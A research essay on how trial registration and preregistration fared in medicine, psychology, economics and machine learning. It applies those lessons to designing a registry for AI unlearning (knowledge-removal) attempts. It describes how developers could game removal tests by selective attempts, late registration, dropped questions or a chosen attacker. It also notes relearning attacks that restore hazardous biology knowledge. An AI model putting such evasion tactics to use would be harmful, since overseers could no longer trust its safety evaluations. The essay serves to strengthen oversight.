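The drop from 62% to 31% is weak evidence that registration halved the problem, because the first figure came from comparing articles with protocols and the second from comparing them with registry entries. A protocol is a long document, while a registry entry may contain a single line about each outcome. Many different articles could match a vague entry, so checking against the registry misses some switches that checking against the protocol would catch. The Danish trials also came from every kind of journal, and almost all of them from specialist ones.

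The discrepancy rate also did not fall as registration became routine. *Comparison of registered and published outcomes in randomized controlled trials*, a systematic review of 27 such comparisons, found a median discrepancy rate of 38% in the eight limited to trials published after 2007. In the more reliable comparisons that covered more than one trial, the rate ranged from 27% to 49%. However, many trials published after 2007 had started years earlier, and none of the comparisons was limited to trials completed after FDAAA.

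There is little evidence from more recent years. The TARG Meta-Research Group's *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023) reviewed comparisons of plans with publications across all disciplines, but its search ended in December 2019.

Discussions of FDAAA sometimes cite a much higher figure, 74%, from *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications* (Talebi, Redberg and Ross, 2020). The paper examined 94 late-stage trials that had both results on the registry and an article in a high-impact journal, and found at least one discrepancy between the two in 74% of them. This figure covers more than outcome switching. It also counts mismatches in the patients' age or sex, the number who completed the trial, the details of the treatment and the serious adverse events, as well as cases in which the two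 sources used formats that couldn't be compared. Many of the differences were small.

The primary outcome differed between the registry and the article in 20 of the 94 trials. In 19 of these, both named the same outcome but gave different results for it, and in only one did they name different outcomes. That single case probably understates how often outcomes were switched. Talebi and colleagues compared the articles with the results on the registry, not with the original plan, so they would have missed any switch that a sponsor made in both places. The registry also listed 128 primary outcomes for these trials and the articles only 112, so some articles seem to have left one out.

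The 19 mismatched results show a different weakness, which is that publishing a result twice doesn't guarantee that either version is correct. A developer could likewise register a relearning test and report results for that same test, but give the regulator one score and the public another.

### Fifty-eight letters to the editors

Most of this research appeared years after the trials, when a correction could do little good. The COMPare project at the University of Oxford tried to correct the record as trials were published (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019, *COMPare*). The team checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. They compared each article with the protocol, or with the registry entry if no pre-trial protocol was available, and wrote to the journal about every trial with an undeclared change.

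All five journals were listed as endorsing CONSORT, a set of guidelines for reporting trials. CONSORT allows researchers to change outcomes after a trial has begun, as long as they say so and explain why. The project therefore counted a declared change as correct reporting.

Of the 67 trials, 58 needed a letter correcting how their outcomes were reported. The articles correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the planned secondary ones. They also included 365 new outcomes that the researchers hadn't declared as new, or about five per trial.

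| Journal | Trials checked | Planned primary outcomes reported correctly | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 4 of 9 | 5 | 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 1 of 4 | 2 | 2 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 18 of 22 | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 24 of 34 | 20 | 16 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 27 of 28 | 20 | 0 |

The journals published 23 of the 58 letters. *The Lancet* printed most of its letters, but after an average of 150 days. The *BMJ* posted its two online as comments and formally corrected one trial. *Annals* accepted all five but restricted the discussion that followed.

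Some editors' replies showed that they disagreed with the standard or hadn't understood it. Editors at the *New England Journal of Medicine* answered that they used their own judgement about which outcomes to report. Those at *Annals* suggested that switching was acceptable if it didn't affect the study's main results. Several editors seemed not to know that CONSORT permits outcome changes if researchers declare them.

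The editors were partly right. A single missing secondary outcome was enough for an article to need a letter, so the problem was often less serious than it sounds, and the *New England Journal of Medicine* had reported almost all of its primary outcomes correctly. Journals also have limited space, and the average trial in the sample had planned 12 secondary outcomes. But 13 of the 67 articles left out a planned primary outcome, and an article can declare a change in one sentence so that readers can decide whether it matters.

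Goldacre and colleagues published all their coding so anyone could challenge it. They learned of two mistakes among the 756 discrepancies they recorded. Poor checking therefore can't explain the journals' refusals.

### Why did positive heart trials become rare?

The most striking evidence in favour of registration comes from large trials funded mainly by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) reviewed 55 trials of drugs or dietary supplements for heart disease, each costing more than $500,000 a year. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards.

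None of the earlier trials had been registered before publication, and all of the later ones had. Kaplan and Irvin suggest that researchers used to measure many things and highlight whichever came out best, and that registration prevented this.

Their best support comes from checking which other results the later researchers could have featured. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some heart-related measure other than the primary outcome. If the researchers had been free to choose which outcome to feature, between 12 and 14 of the 25 trials could have claimed a positive result, roughly the same success rate as the older trials.

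Burying is an unlikely explanation, because nearly all trials of this size reach a journal. If the institute's researchers had started to suppress failures, the share of positive results would also have gone up. But Kaplan and Irvin consider several other possibilities:

- **Tougher comparisons.** A new drug has more trouble beating an existing treatment than a placebo. This doesn't fit, since 60% of the earlier trials and 64% of the later ones used a placebo.
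- **Industry money.** Companies helped to pay for 23 of the 25 later trials or gave them drugs. That should have made positive results more common, if it had any effect.
- **Better ordinary care.** Patients in both arms of a recent trial receive better treatment than patients did in the 1980s, so a new drug has less left to improve. Kaplan and Irvin accept that this could explain part of the trend.
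- **More control by the institute.** It took a direct part in nearly 80% of the later trials, while outside researchers had designed most of the earlier ones.

Another possible explanation is a change in what the trials measured. Many of the older ones used blood pressure, weight or the state of an artery as the main outcome, and a drug can improve these more easily than it can prevent deaths or heart attacks. By a rough sorting of the outcomes in the paper, 16 of the 30 earlier trials did this, but only four of the 25 later ones. This can't be the full explanation, because among the trials that measured deaths, heart attacks, strokes and similar events, the share with a benefit still fell from seven of 14 to one of 21.

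Timing is a more serious problem for the registration theory. Kaplan and Irvin counted a trial as registered if it had an entry before *publication*. According to the paper's dates, 18 of the 25 later trials started before ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, so their researchers could not have registered a plan in advance. Yet only one of those 18 found a benefit, compared with one of the seven that started in 2000 or later. Positive results had become rare even among trials registered years after they started.

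Registration could still have had some influence on these 18. A researcher who registers halfway through a trial, without having seen the results, is committed from then on. Or the institute may already have begun to insist on fixed outcomes, and the registry entries only recorded them. In that case, any effect came from the fixed plan, and the registry was one way of publicizing it.

Later research on other large trials suggests that disappointing results are normal for them. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* (2024) examined 120 very large trials. The main outcome significantly favoured the tested treatment in 33 of them (28%), and the very large trials tended to have less favourable results than earlier, smaller ones. Treatments often reach very large trials because they did well in smaller ones, and some of that early success is luck. Large trials would therefore produce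 many null results even if nobody had ever switched an outcome.

A 2026 paper on fertility treatment, *A Bayesian reevaluation of randomized controlled trials in assisted reproductive technology*, shows a similar pattern in 35 trials from four leading journals. The share with a non-significant main result rose from 60% in 2010–2015 to 75% in 2021–2025, while the share with at least 700 participants rose from 20% to 83%. The trend is weak evidence because the first period contains only five trials. But registration rules can't easily explain it, since the journals required registration throughout.

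Kaplan and Irvin say their study can't show cause and effect. It gives good reason to think that researchers' freedom to choose their outcomes could have produced the success rate seen before registration, but it doesn't show that registration ended that freedom.

### A plan that nobody compares with the report

Registration affected the two problems differently, partly because missing results are much easier to detect than switched outcomes. When a sponsor registers a trial and posts no results, the results section of the entry is empty. A simple program can find every such gap, which is how the FDAAA TrialsTracker works. Detecting a switched outcome requires comparing the measure named in the entry with the one featured in the article, because each document looks complete by itself.

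Detecting a switched outcome requires someone to compare the registered plan with the published article. Goldacre and colleagues needed between one and seven hours per trial, and then had a senior colleague repeat the work. The comparison is slow because researchers describe the same outcome in different words, put it in an appendix or change the date of measurement. One of the diabetes trials that Phillips and colleagues examined had failed on its planned outcome, average blood sugar after 52 weeks. The article reported an improvement after 13 weeks, and only a reader who knew the planned date could tell that the outcome had been switched.

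Peer reviewers may be well placed to do this because they read the article before it is published, but little research has examined whether they do. *Influence of peer review on the reporting of primary outcome(s)* (2018) described itself as the only known study to look specifically at how peer review affects the reporting of primary outcomes.

Journals presented 11 antidepressant trials as successes that FDA reviewers did not judge positive. The reviewers were no smarter than the journals' readers, but they had the protocol and could rerun the analysis on the raw data, and a company that ignored its planned outcome risked losing its approval.

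But the FDA's knowledge didn't reach doctors. Turner et al. found the reviews of the four newer drugs on the agency's website, but for the eight older ones they used paper copies that colleagues had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. A confidential registry of unlearning attempts could have the same problem. The regulator would know that a developer had dropped its planned relearning test, while customers and other researchers would see only the multiple-choice score.

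Registration might also deter researchers from switching outcomes if they expected someone to check, but in practice the risk was small. About a third of registered trials still published a different primary outcome from the one they had registered, and when one group did check, journals printed fewer than half of its letters about the discrepancies. No study here tested whether switching falls when checks are routine and discrepancies have consequences.

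Removal attempts would be easier to check than trials in one way, because an entry can name an exact set of questions, a scoring program and a pass mark, and software could compare these with the final report in seconds. This advantage would be lost if a registry accepted "resistance to relearning" as a primary outcome, since the developer could later choose among dozens of relearning tests and claim to have kept to its plan.

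### Registering too late

All of this depends on registering a trial before its results exist, which often doesn't happen. *Is Mandatory Prospective Trial Registration Working to Prevent Publication of Unregistered Trials* looked at five psychiatry journals that required authors to register trials before enrolling patients. Between 2009 and mid-2013, the journals published 181 trials subject to this rule. Of these, 21 were unregistered and 61 were registered after the trial began, so 45% broke a condition that the journals said they enforced.

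The length of the delay matters. Seven of the 61 registered less than a month late, when most trials would have had hardly any data, but 30 registered at least a year late. Of the 323 trials from leading journals in 2008, 48 registered only after they had ended.

These problems extended beyond one specialty. An-Wen Chan, who had also led the Danish research, led a study of 113 trial protocols approved in 2007. HealthExec reports that only 61% of the trials had been registered within a month of starting.

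Registering a trial late can defeat the purpose of registration. Suppose a researcher plans to measure depression with one questionnaire, finds no effect, and finds a good result on another. If she registers at that point, she can name the second questionnaire as her primary outcome. Her article will then match the entry, and a project like COMPare would find nothing to correct unless it noticed the registration date. An honest researcher who registered on time and later changed an outcome for a good reason would look worse than she does.

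Late registration also lets researchers choose which trials to register. Phillips and colleagues found that before FDAAA, 79% of the trials that the FDA judged positive had a registry entry, compared with 40% of the others. After the law, all of the trials had one. But they searched for entries in 2016, long after the trials, and did not separate early registrations from late ones, so we cannot tell how many trials were registered before the first patient enrolled.

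The editors' rule says journals should refuse any trial that was registered late, but Turner and colleagues note that many journals that claim to follow the rule still publish such trials. Editors have an obvious reason to be lenient when a result is interesting, and refusing the trial would also bury its result.

Registering after the results are known is a greater danger for removal attempts than for trials, because a removal attempt can finish in hours. A developer could run several, then register only the one that passed and list the test it passed as the primary outcome. The public record would then show one attempt, one planned test and one success. To prevent this, the registry has to record when the developer submitted the plan, rather than rely on a date the developer enters. The developer also has to show from computing records that the run began later, because the registry's timestamp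 proves only when the plan was submitted.

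## What has preregistration done in psychology, economics and machine learning?

Psychology and economics may be better guides than medicine to what a registry of unlearning attempts would achieve. Many experiments in these fields are cheap and quick, so researchers can often repeat them in the hope of a better result. They also tend to have more freedom in how they analyse their data than researchers running drug trials. Unlearning attempts are similar in both ways, whereas a drug trial can take years and its sponsor can rarely run it again. In psychology and economics, registering a study seems to have done little on its own to reduce selective reporting. Registration seems to have worked better where researchers registered a detailed plan or had a journal approve it in advance.

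Psychologists turned to preregistration after many published findings failed to replicate. *Comparing dream to reality* (Claesen, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) describes a project that repeated 100 studies. The original studies produced 97 statistically significant results, but the repeats produced only 36, and the average effect was half as large. One suspected cause is p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until the p-value falls below 0.05. A researcher might drop a few unusual participants or keep recruiting until the result becomes significant. Each choice may be defensible, so readers can't tell that anything is wrong.

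### Approving a study before its results exist

Some psychology journals offer registered reports, in which researchers submit their question, methods and planned analysis before they run the study. If reviewers approve the plan, the journal guarantees to publish the paper whatever the results. The researchers then have much less reason to hunt for a positive result, and the journal can't reject the paper for lacking one.

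*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports with a random sample of 152 ordinary psychology papers. The results supported the paper's first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports. The 96% is too high to be believable, because even if every hypothesis had been true, studies with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect would have confirmed only about 80% of them.

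The gap may still overstate the format's effect, because researchers chose which format to use, and those testing doubtful claims have more to gain from guaranteed publication. Scheel and colleagues call a reduction in publication bias or false positives a plausible explanation, and their comparison can't support a stronger conclusion.

A developer could copy part of the registered report format by having an outside reviewer approve its removal test before the attempt. The format also guarantees psychologists a publication even if their hypothesis fails. That guarantee is harder to copy, because a developer whose removal fails still has a model that contains the knowledge and so would have a strong reason to prefer a pass.

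### Plans that nobody reviews

In ordinary preregistration, researchers post a plan in a public database and no journal reviews it first. In *Effectiveness of Preregistration in Psychology*, van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues compared 193 preregistered studies with 193 similar ones that weren't preregistered. The two groups reported significant results about equally often, and their effects were similar in size.

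Preregistration could still have helped. The preregistered studies had much larger samples, averaging 960 against 537, and larger samples detect more real effects, so the same share of significant results could include fewer false ones. The estimate was also imprecise, but there was no sign of a drop like the one Scheel and colleagues found for registered reports.

One reason may be that researchers often depart from their plans. Claesen and colleagues examined the first articles to earn a "Preregistered" badge from the journal *Psychological Science*, between 2015 and 2017. They had to set aside 11 of the 38 plans. Four were too hard to find or identify with certainty, and seven lacked basic details, most often the statistical analysis. That left 27 studies to compare with their plans:

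| What the article did | Studies |
|---|---|
| Followed the plan | 2 |
| Departed from it and disclosed every change | 1 |
| Disclosed some changes but not all | 15 |
| Disclosed none of the changes | 9 |

Thirteen studies had undisclosed changes to the statistical analysis, 12 to the rules for excluding data and five to the sample size. Some departures were trivial. One team recruited 81 children instead of 80 by mistake, and said so. Claesen and colleagues gave researchers the benefit of the doubt in unclear cases, but they didn't assess whether the changes made the results look better. Their figures therefore show how often a reader who trusted the badge would have been wrong about the plan, not how often researchers p-hacked.

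The changes to exclusion rules are the most worrying for knowledge removal. A developer who sees that an unlearned model still answers certain test questions correctly could discard those questions as ambiguous. The article or report would still name the registered test, and only someone who counted the questions would notice that some were missing.

Larger comparisons found similar problems. *Selective Hypothesis Reporting in Psychology* matched 459 preregistrations with the articles that followed. In 52% of the studies, the researchers left out a hypothesis they had registered, and in 57% they added one. In 18%, they changed the direction of a prediction, for example from higher scores to lower ones. Van den Akker, Bakker and colleagues found that psychologists generally described how they would measure each variable more clearly than the other parts of their plans, and followed that part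 more closely. They departed from their plans mainly in how they collected data, which statistical models they used and what they excluded. A developer who registered only the name of a test could therefore still make the changes that psychologists make most often.

*A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals* found a slightly better record, with four papers, or 28% of the sample, either keeping to their plans or disclosing every change.

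### A registration without an analysis plan

Economists have the best evidence on how much detail matters in a preregistration. Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, collected 15,992 test results from 314 articles on randomised trials, published in 15 leading economics journals between 2018 and 2021. Some researchers had registered only a general description of their trial, while others had also attached a pre-analysis plan, which sets out which hypotheses they will test and how.

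The team looked for p-hacking by examining results close to the usual threshold for significance. A z-statistic is an estimate divided by its standard error, and a result is significant at the 5% level if its z-statistic is above 1.96 (or below −1.96). P-hacking moves some results from just below 1.96 to just above it, creating a cluster there that we would otherwise have no reason to expect.

Preregistration alone made no detectable difference to the share of near-threshold results that were significant. Among preregistered trials, however, this share was about ten percentage points lower if the researchers had attached an analysis plan. Brodeur and colleagues also estimated how much journals favoured significant results:

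| Type of trial | Likelihood of publishing a significant result, relative to a non-significant one |
|---|---|
| Not preregistered | 1.67 |
| Preregistered (all) | 1.65 |
| Preregistered without an analysis plan | 2.09 |
| Preregistered with an analysis plan | 1.38 |

The plans may not explain the whole difference. Trials registered without a plan did worse than unregistered trials, and it's hard to see why registering a trial would increase the bias. More careful researchers may be more likely to write a plan, so the table may partly compare careful researchers with less careful ones. The team also counted any attached document as a complete plan, without grading its quality.

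The definition of preregistration was also loose. A trial qualified if the researchers registered it before it ended, even if they already had most of the data. Only 29 articles met the stricter condition of registering before the trial began. Those articles still showed a bump in results near the 5% threshold, though 29 is too few for a firm conclusion.

Bare registration may have made researchers feel some obligation to report what they had listed, since articles on preregistered trials reported 59 test results on average, compared with 48 for articles on other trials. But the journal version of the paper, published in 2024, concludes that registrations are often not detailed enough to limit what researchers do once they have the data. An unlearning registration that said only "we will try to remove pathogen knowledge from this model" would have the same weakness.

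Journal rules didn't guarantee early registration either. From January 2018, the American Economic Association's journals required researchers to register every field experiment they submitted. Only 35% of the test results in those journals came from trials registered before they ended.

### The NeurIPS workshops

Machine learning researchers have tried registered reports on a small scale. In 2020, a group tested the idea at a workshop at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference. Bertinetto, Henriques and colleagues argued in *The pre-registration experiment* (2020) that the field rewards papers for beating the best existing score, so researchers often leave out negative results and other groups waste time repeating the same failures.

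Researchers submitted a proposal with no experimental results, and reviewers judged the idea and the planned experiments. After acceptance, the researchers ran the experiments and could submit a full paper to a published volume. According to the workshop's 2021 website, *Pre-registration in a nutshell*, reviewers at this second stage checked that the researchers had made a good-faith attempt to carry out the plan, and negative results were welcome.

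PMLR's *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning* (2020) lists 23 full papers from the first round. At least one proposal from the workshop's programme, on competing agents, isn't among them. The organisers accepted ten proposals for the second round in 2021, but dblp's *2nd Pre-Registration Workshop @ NeurIPS 2021, Virtual* (2021) lists only three papers with results. dblp's index of the series, *NIPS Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning*, shows no later volumes.

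The other seven teams had about six months between acceptance and the deadline for results. They may have published elsewhere, run out of time or lost interest after a disappointing result. The workshop promised to welcome negative results but could not require teams to report, and most of the second group did not report where planned. A registry for removal attempts would need something stronger than an invitation to report, because a developer with a failed removal has more to lose than a researcher with a failed idea.

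The workshops did not change wider practice. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, describe them as small initiatives with few submissions, and report that AI research venues do not require preregistration. The extra work may be a smaller obstacle than it seems. *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021), an early proposal for language technology research, reports from experience that a plan adds little work to a project, partly because researchers have to write similar descriptions anyway.

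*Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026) gives an example of a fuller record, from a search for ways to shrink language models using ideas from physics. Before each pilot, the researchers posted a short, timestamped plan in a public repository. One measure, named in advance, decided whether the idea passed. They also kept a catalogue that they could add to but not edit, with an entry for every idea they tried, including the ones they abandoned and what they learned from them. Software compared each new proposal with the old entries to catch repeats.

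The project's overall result was negative. Because the catalogue included every attempt, the researchers could draw a conclusion about the whole group of ideas instead of publishing whichever one did best. Their approach was similar to the three duties proposed for removal attempts, and it required only ordinary software tools. However, they adopted it voluntarily and had no product to defend.

### A protocol for AI evaluations

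Carro, Burnell and colleagues (2026), in *PREP-Eval*, offer a general procedure for planning and reporting tests of AI systems. It has six phases:

1. **Goals and objectives.** The evaluators state what the evaluation is for and what would count as success.
2. **Evaluation design.** They choose the tests and decide how to analyse the results.
3. **Project plan.** They write a full plan and register it in a database that records the date.
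4. **Data collection.** They run pilot tests, document any changes and then collect the full data.
5. **Data analysis.** They carry out the planned analysis and examine anything unexpected.
6. **Conclusions and review.** They write a final report, explain every departure from the plan and add the report to the registration.

The registration at the end of phase 3 can be public or private, and evaluators may choose to share it with only a trusted reviewer. They may also change the plan later, as long as they explain why. This rule is sensible because a pilot can show that a test is broken, but the psychology studies suggest that people often won't disclose changes unless someone checks.

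Carro and colleagues also suggest a way to catch evaluators who run a study first and register it afterwards. If an outside reviewer can require even minor changes to the plan, someone who already has the results can't easily comply. This could deter evaluators when the study is expensive to run, but if it takes only an hour, they can just run it again with the changes.

The paper applies the protocol to six cases:

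- searching for prompts that make GPT-3 say false things
- testing fairness among groups of AI agents
- testing a customer service agent
- checking how varied a set of test cases is
- evaluating models that monitor their own reasoning
- choosing between two face recognition systems

Five of the six cases reconstruct existing studies, and the sixth is hypothetical. Three stop at the registration stage. The cases show that the protocol can describe many kinds of evaluation, but none tests whether registering a plan changes what evaluators report. Carro and colleagues note that the UK's AI Security Institute has said it preregisters evaluations to speed up its work while maintaining quality.

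For removal attempts, the protocol's main gap is that it begins only once there is a system to evaluate. A developer could make 27 attempts, pick the most promising model and only then register a careful evaluation of it. The developer would have followed every phase, but the other 26 attempts would remain unreported. The protocol's creators say it is a poor fit for very short projects, and many unlearning runs are short. They consider it most useful when the results will serve as evidence in an audit or a high-stakes decision, and removal claims fit that description well.

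### One question, 2,430 experiments

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) covers psychology experiments on language models, which are even closer to unlearning in cost and speed. Researchers increasingly run these experiments, and they can repeat one with a new prompt or model for pennies.

To show how much such choices matter, Vaccaro tested whether language models are prone to anchoring, the human tendency to let a number seen earlier influence an estimate. The experiment combined nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and a reasonable answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for handling outliers. This produced 2,430 versions, each of which a researcher might reasonably have chosen.

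Vaccaro scored each version on an index where 0 means no anchoring and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The scores ranged from below 0, meaning the estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1. A researcher could therefore pick versions that showed human-like anchoring, no anchoring or the reverse. They could even select three models that agreed and present them as proof that the finding was robust.

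Some of this variation must be real, since different models may well respond differently to an anchor. The experiment doesn't separate real differences from noise, and Vaccaro presents it only as an illustration. Either way, a reader who saw only one version would be misled. A reader would be misled in the same way by a report of only the success of a removal method that works on one model with one set of prompts and fails on most others.

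Vaccaro's proposed template requires researchers to register the exact model version, settings and full text of every prompt, along with the main outcome and the rules for excluding answers. If they plan to test several models, they must list them all in advance and report them all. They must also confirm that they haven't started collecting data.

The most useful addition for removal attempts is the pilot history, in which researchers state how many prompts they tried during development, which models they tested and whether early results shaped the hypothesis. It isn't wrong to try 15 prompts before choosing one, but readers should know about the other 14. The template also permits plans with several stages, as long as researchers write the rule for each change beforehand. For example, an unlearning team could specify how it will adjust its settings if the first run fails.

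Vaccaro is too optimistic about the record in psychology. The paper cites three studies as early evidence that preregistered research reports smaller effects and more null results. But in one of them, *Preregistration in practice*, van den Akker and colleagues compared 193 pairs of studies and did not find a lower proportion of positive results among the preregistered ones. The case for the template depends more on the template's details than on the general success of preregistration.

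### Is registration pointless when a run costs a dollar?

Vaccaro's paper also answers an objection from the economist John Horton and colleagues, who wrote in 2023 about using language models as simulated people. They argued that if an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, it is "hard to see what the benefit would be" of preregistering it. By Vaccaro's account, they think preregistration works for traditional experiments because high costs already discourage researchers from trying many versions.

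Vaccaro replies that a hidden search is easy precisely because it takes few resources, so researchers need some other restraint. The paper compares this with reviews that combine the results of published studies. Anyone can reanalyse those studies with almost no resources, yet registering such reviews in advance is now widely accepted. This shows that researchers are willing to register work that takes few resources, but not that registration makes the work more reliable.

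Suppose an unlearning run on a small model costs a dollar, and a developer tries the 64 combinations of settings described earlier, for a total of $64. If none of the attempts works, but each has an independent 5% chance of passing the test anyway, there is a 96% chance that at least one will pass. Vaccaro is right that the developer could easily hide this search. Horton and colleagues' doubts are also reasonable, because the developer could register the combination that passed late, as some trial researchers do, and then run it again. Vaccaro accepts that a dishonest researcher can lie about the pilot history, but argues that a record at least makes the lie riskier.

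Because the experiments cost little, an auditor could also ask the developer to run the winning method ten more times with new random seeds, which would soon expose a lucky pass. But like a retest on fresh questions, this would catch only luck. The developer could still leave out three other tests that the model failed.

Repeating a run also requires access to the model and the data. Anyone can rerun a published method on an open model with TOFU's invented authors, but outsiders can't do this with a company's private model and a confidential collection of documents about pathogens, however little a run costs the company. Sharing the code doesn't solve this because, as Vaccaro points out, the final code shows how to reproduce the reported result but not what the researchers tried before it, and reviewers rarely have time to test the alternatives. The low cost of a run is therefore a weak argument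 against registering the removals that outsiders most need to trust.

At the other extreme, filtering the training data can require a full training run for each attempt. A developer might manage three of these, and if none of them worked, the chance of at least one false pass would be only 14% under the same assumptions. High costs limit the number of attempts here, as they do in medicine. The objection about dollar experiments doesn't apply, and writing a plan would add almost nothing to the cost. But tests of the finished model are still cheap, so the developer can run many of them and report the best result. Registering the evaluation in advance would therefore matter more than counting the attempts.

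Many projects run hundreds of pilots that take little compute before one compute-intensive attempt on the model that the developer plans to release. Registering only the final attempt would hide most of the search, but an honest record of the pilots would reveal it.

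## What should a registry entry fix, and what should the developer not see?

Economists who registered only a general description of their trials showed no less p-hacking than those who registered nothing. The usefulness of a registry of unlearning attempts would therefore depend heavily on what each entry had to contain. A useful entry fixes the choices a developer could otherwise make after seeing the results. But if the entry names the exact test, the developer knows what its model has to pass, so an outside evaluator may need to keep part of the test hidden.

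### What each field prevents

The entry should begin with the exact claim, including whether the developer is trying to remove knowledge or suppress it. Removal is harder, and a developer that hasn't specified its aim can fail to remove the knowledge and then report suppression in words that sound like removal. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Declare and Justify* that developers should also state and justify the assumptions behind a safety evaluation. One such assumption is that a model that fails the test also couldn't perform the dangerous task. In the pathogen case, the developer would have to explain why a model that can't answer the exam questions couldn't help someone grow the virus.

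The entry then identifies the starting model by a fingerprint, a short string of characters that software computes from the file of weights. Changing even one weight changes the fingerprint. This stops a developer from trying a method on a model that had learned little of the material and reporting the result as if it came from the registered model. If the developer also records the finished model's fingerprint, the developer can't use one checkpoint to show forgetting and another to show that the model is still useful.

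A developer can also fingerprint the documents in its forget set and retain set, which fixes both sets without publishing them. It then can't drop documents on which unlearning failed, or retained subjects that the removal damaged, and claim success on the rest. The entry should give the original model's scores on both sets, so readers can check that there was something to remove.

The method field covers the algorithm, its settings and the tuning budget, meaning how many pilot runs the developer makes and what it may adjust between them. Vaccaro's template includes a similar pilot history. A stated budget stops a developer from presenting the best of 64 combinations as the only one it tried. A rule as simple as "the checkpoint at step 2,000" is enough to stop it from picking the best checkpoint within a single run.

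The primary outcome needs the most detail, because a developer could otherwise switch it. The developer has to name the questions, the scoring program, the comparison model and the result that counts as a pass. *Unlearning by Extrapolating a Shrink-and-Heal Lookahead* (2026) contains a good relearning test to copy. The researchers made a small Llama model forget ten of TOFU's invented authors, retrained it on half of them and tested it on the other half, so the retraining didn't directly teach it the answers. They applied the same retraining and test to a model that had never been trained on those authors, and averaged three runs.

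Before the attack, a model unlearned with RMU leaked less than the model that was never trained on the authors (an extraction strength of 0.029 against 0.060), but after the attack it leaked nearly three times as much as that model (0.195 against 0.070). A developer whose entry said only "extraction strength" could report either the pre-attack or the post-attack results. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) makes a similar comparison throughout the attack, using the results of the model trained only on retained data as the target.

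A registry entry needs a separate field for the attacker's access and budget. Access may be limited to a chat window or include the model's weights, and the budget covers training examples, training steps and computing time. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), a model with 7 billion parameters got 26% of the WMDP biology questions right after unlearning with NPO. Three passes of relearning raised this to 51%, and relearning on 60 samples raised it to 63%. A developer that could choose the attacker after testing could report almost any result in that range.

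A stopping rule fixes when the run and its tests end. Without one, a developer could keep adding questions until the unlearning attempt happened to pass, or end a relearning attack before much of the knowledge had come back.

The last field covers deviations from the plan. The developer should log each one with its date, the reason, and whether anyone had seen results by then. *PRISM* (2026), a paper on controlling language models that use software tools, gives a good example. At a reviewer's suggestion, the researchers tested whether certain effects were equivalent to within seven percentage points, and all five comparisons passed. They reported that they had introduced this margin after seeing the main results, and labelled the finding exploratory.

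### How close is close enough?

A removal test needs an equivalence margin, and drug regulators have long dealt with a similar problem. When an effective treatment exists for a deadly disease, researchers can't ethically give patients a placebo, so they try to show that the new drug isn't much worse than the existing one. The FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) explains how companies should define "much worse" before the trial.

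The guidance uses two margins. M1 is the existing drug's whole effect compared with a placebo, estimated from earlier trials. If a new drug might be worse than the existing drug by that much, it might not work at all. M2 is the largest medically acceptable loss of benefit, and it is usually smaller than M1.

One of the FDA's examples is reteplase, a drug for heart attacks. Pooled results from older trials showed that an existing drug, streptokinase, cut deaths by 2.6 percentage points compared with a placebo, with a 95% confidence interval starting at 2.1. The FDA used the more cautious figure, 2.1, as M1. It decided that a new drug must keep at least half of this benefit, which set M2 at 1.05 points. The reteplase trial ruled out an increase in deaths of 1.05 points compared with streptokinase, and the FDA approved the drug.

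A trial passes only if its entire confidence interval is on the right side of the margin. A small trial has a wide interval, so it will usually fail. TOFU's forget quality metric favours small tests instead. In *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026), every method's forget quality was worse when the forget set grew from two authors to ten.

The same reasoning can give a margin for the pathogen case. Suppose that after a relearning attack, the original model answers 64% of a set of questions correctly, and a model that never had the knowledge answers 30%. The gap of 34 points corresponds to M1, because a margin that large would let an untouched model pass. Half of that gap, the usual choice for heart drugs, would be 17 points, which could still let a model pass if it had kept nearly half of the knowledge. Margins of 10 to 15 points are common in antibiotic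 trials, where the drugs have large effects.

Five points, or about 15% of the gap, seems more sensible for a dangerous pathogen, but it is still a judgement. The reteplase margin was a number of deaths, whereas nobody knows how much danger five points on an exam represents, so the developer should have to defend the figure before the attempt. The FDA does not accept a claim of non-inferiority if the company chose the margin after learning the results.

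For hazardous knowledge, only an upper margin is needed, since a model that scores below the comparison model hasn't kept anything dangerous. It may be badly damaged, but testing on the retain set should reveal that. Personal data also needs a lower margin, because unusually poor performance can reveal that someone asked for a removal. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) requires the whole 95% interval to lie between a lower and an upper margin when a company claims equivalence.

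A few unlearning researchers have begun to use equivalence tests. *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (2026), a study of image classifiers, fixed a margin of five points in advance, partly because results varied by three to four points between random seeds. Noise is a poor basis for a safety margin, though, because a less consistent method would be given a wider one.

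*Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether unlearned models matched the original ones on permitted text, within a margin of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. None of the comparisons passed. In one, the scores were 1.0 and 0.979, well within the margin, but the data were too uncertain to rule out a difference larger than the margin.

Developers could also report the smallest margin their data support, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does in a study of what language models can report about their own computation. A reader who would have chosen a margin of three points instead of five could then see whether the model met the stricter standard.

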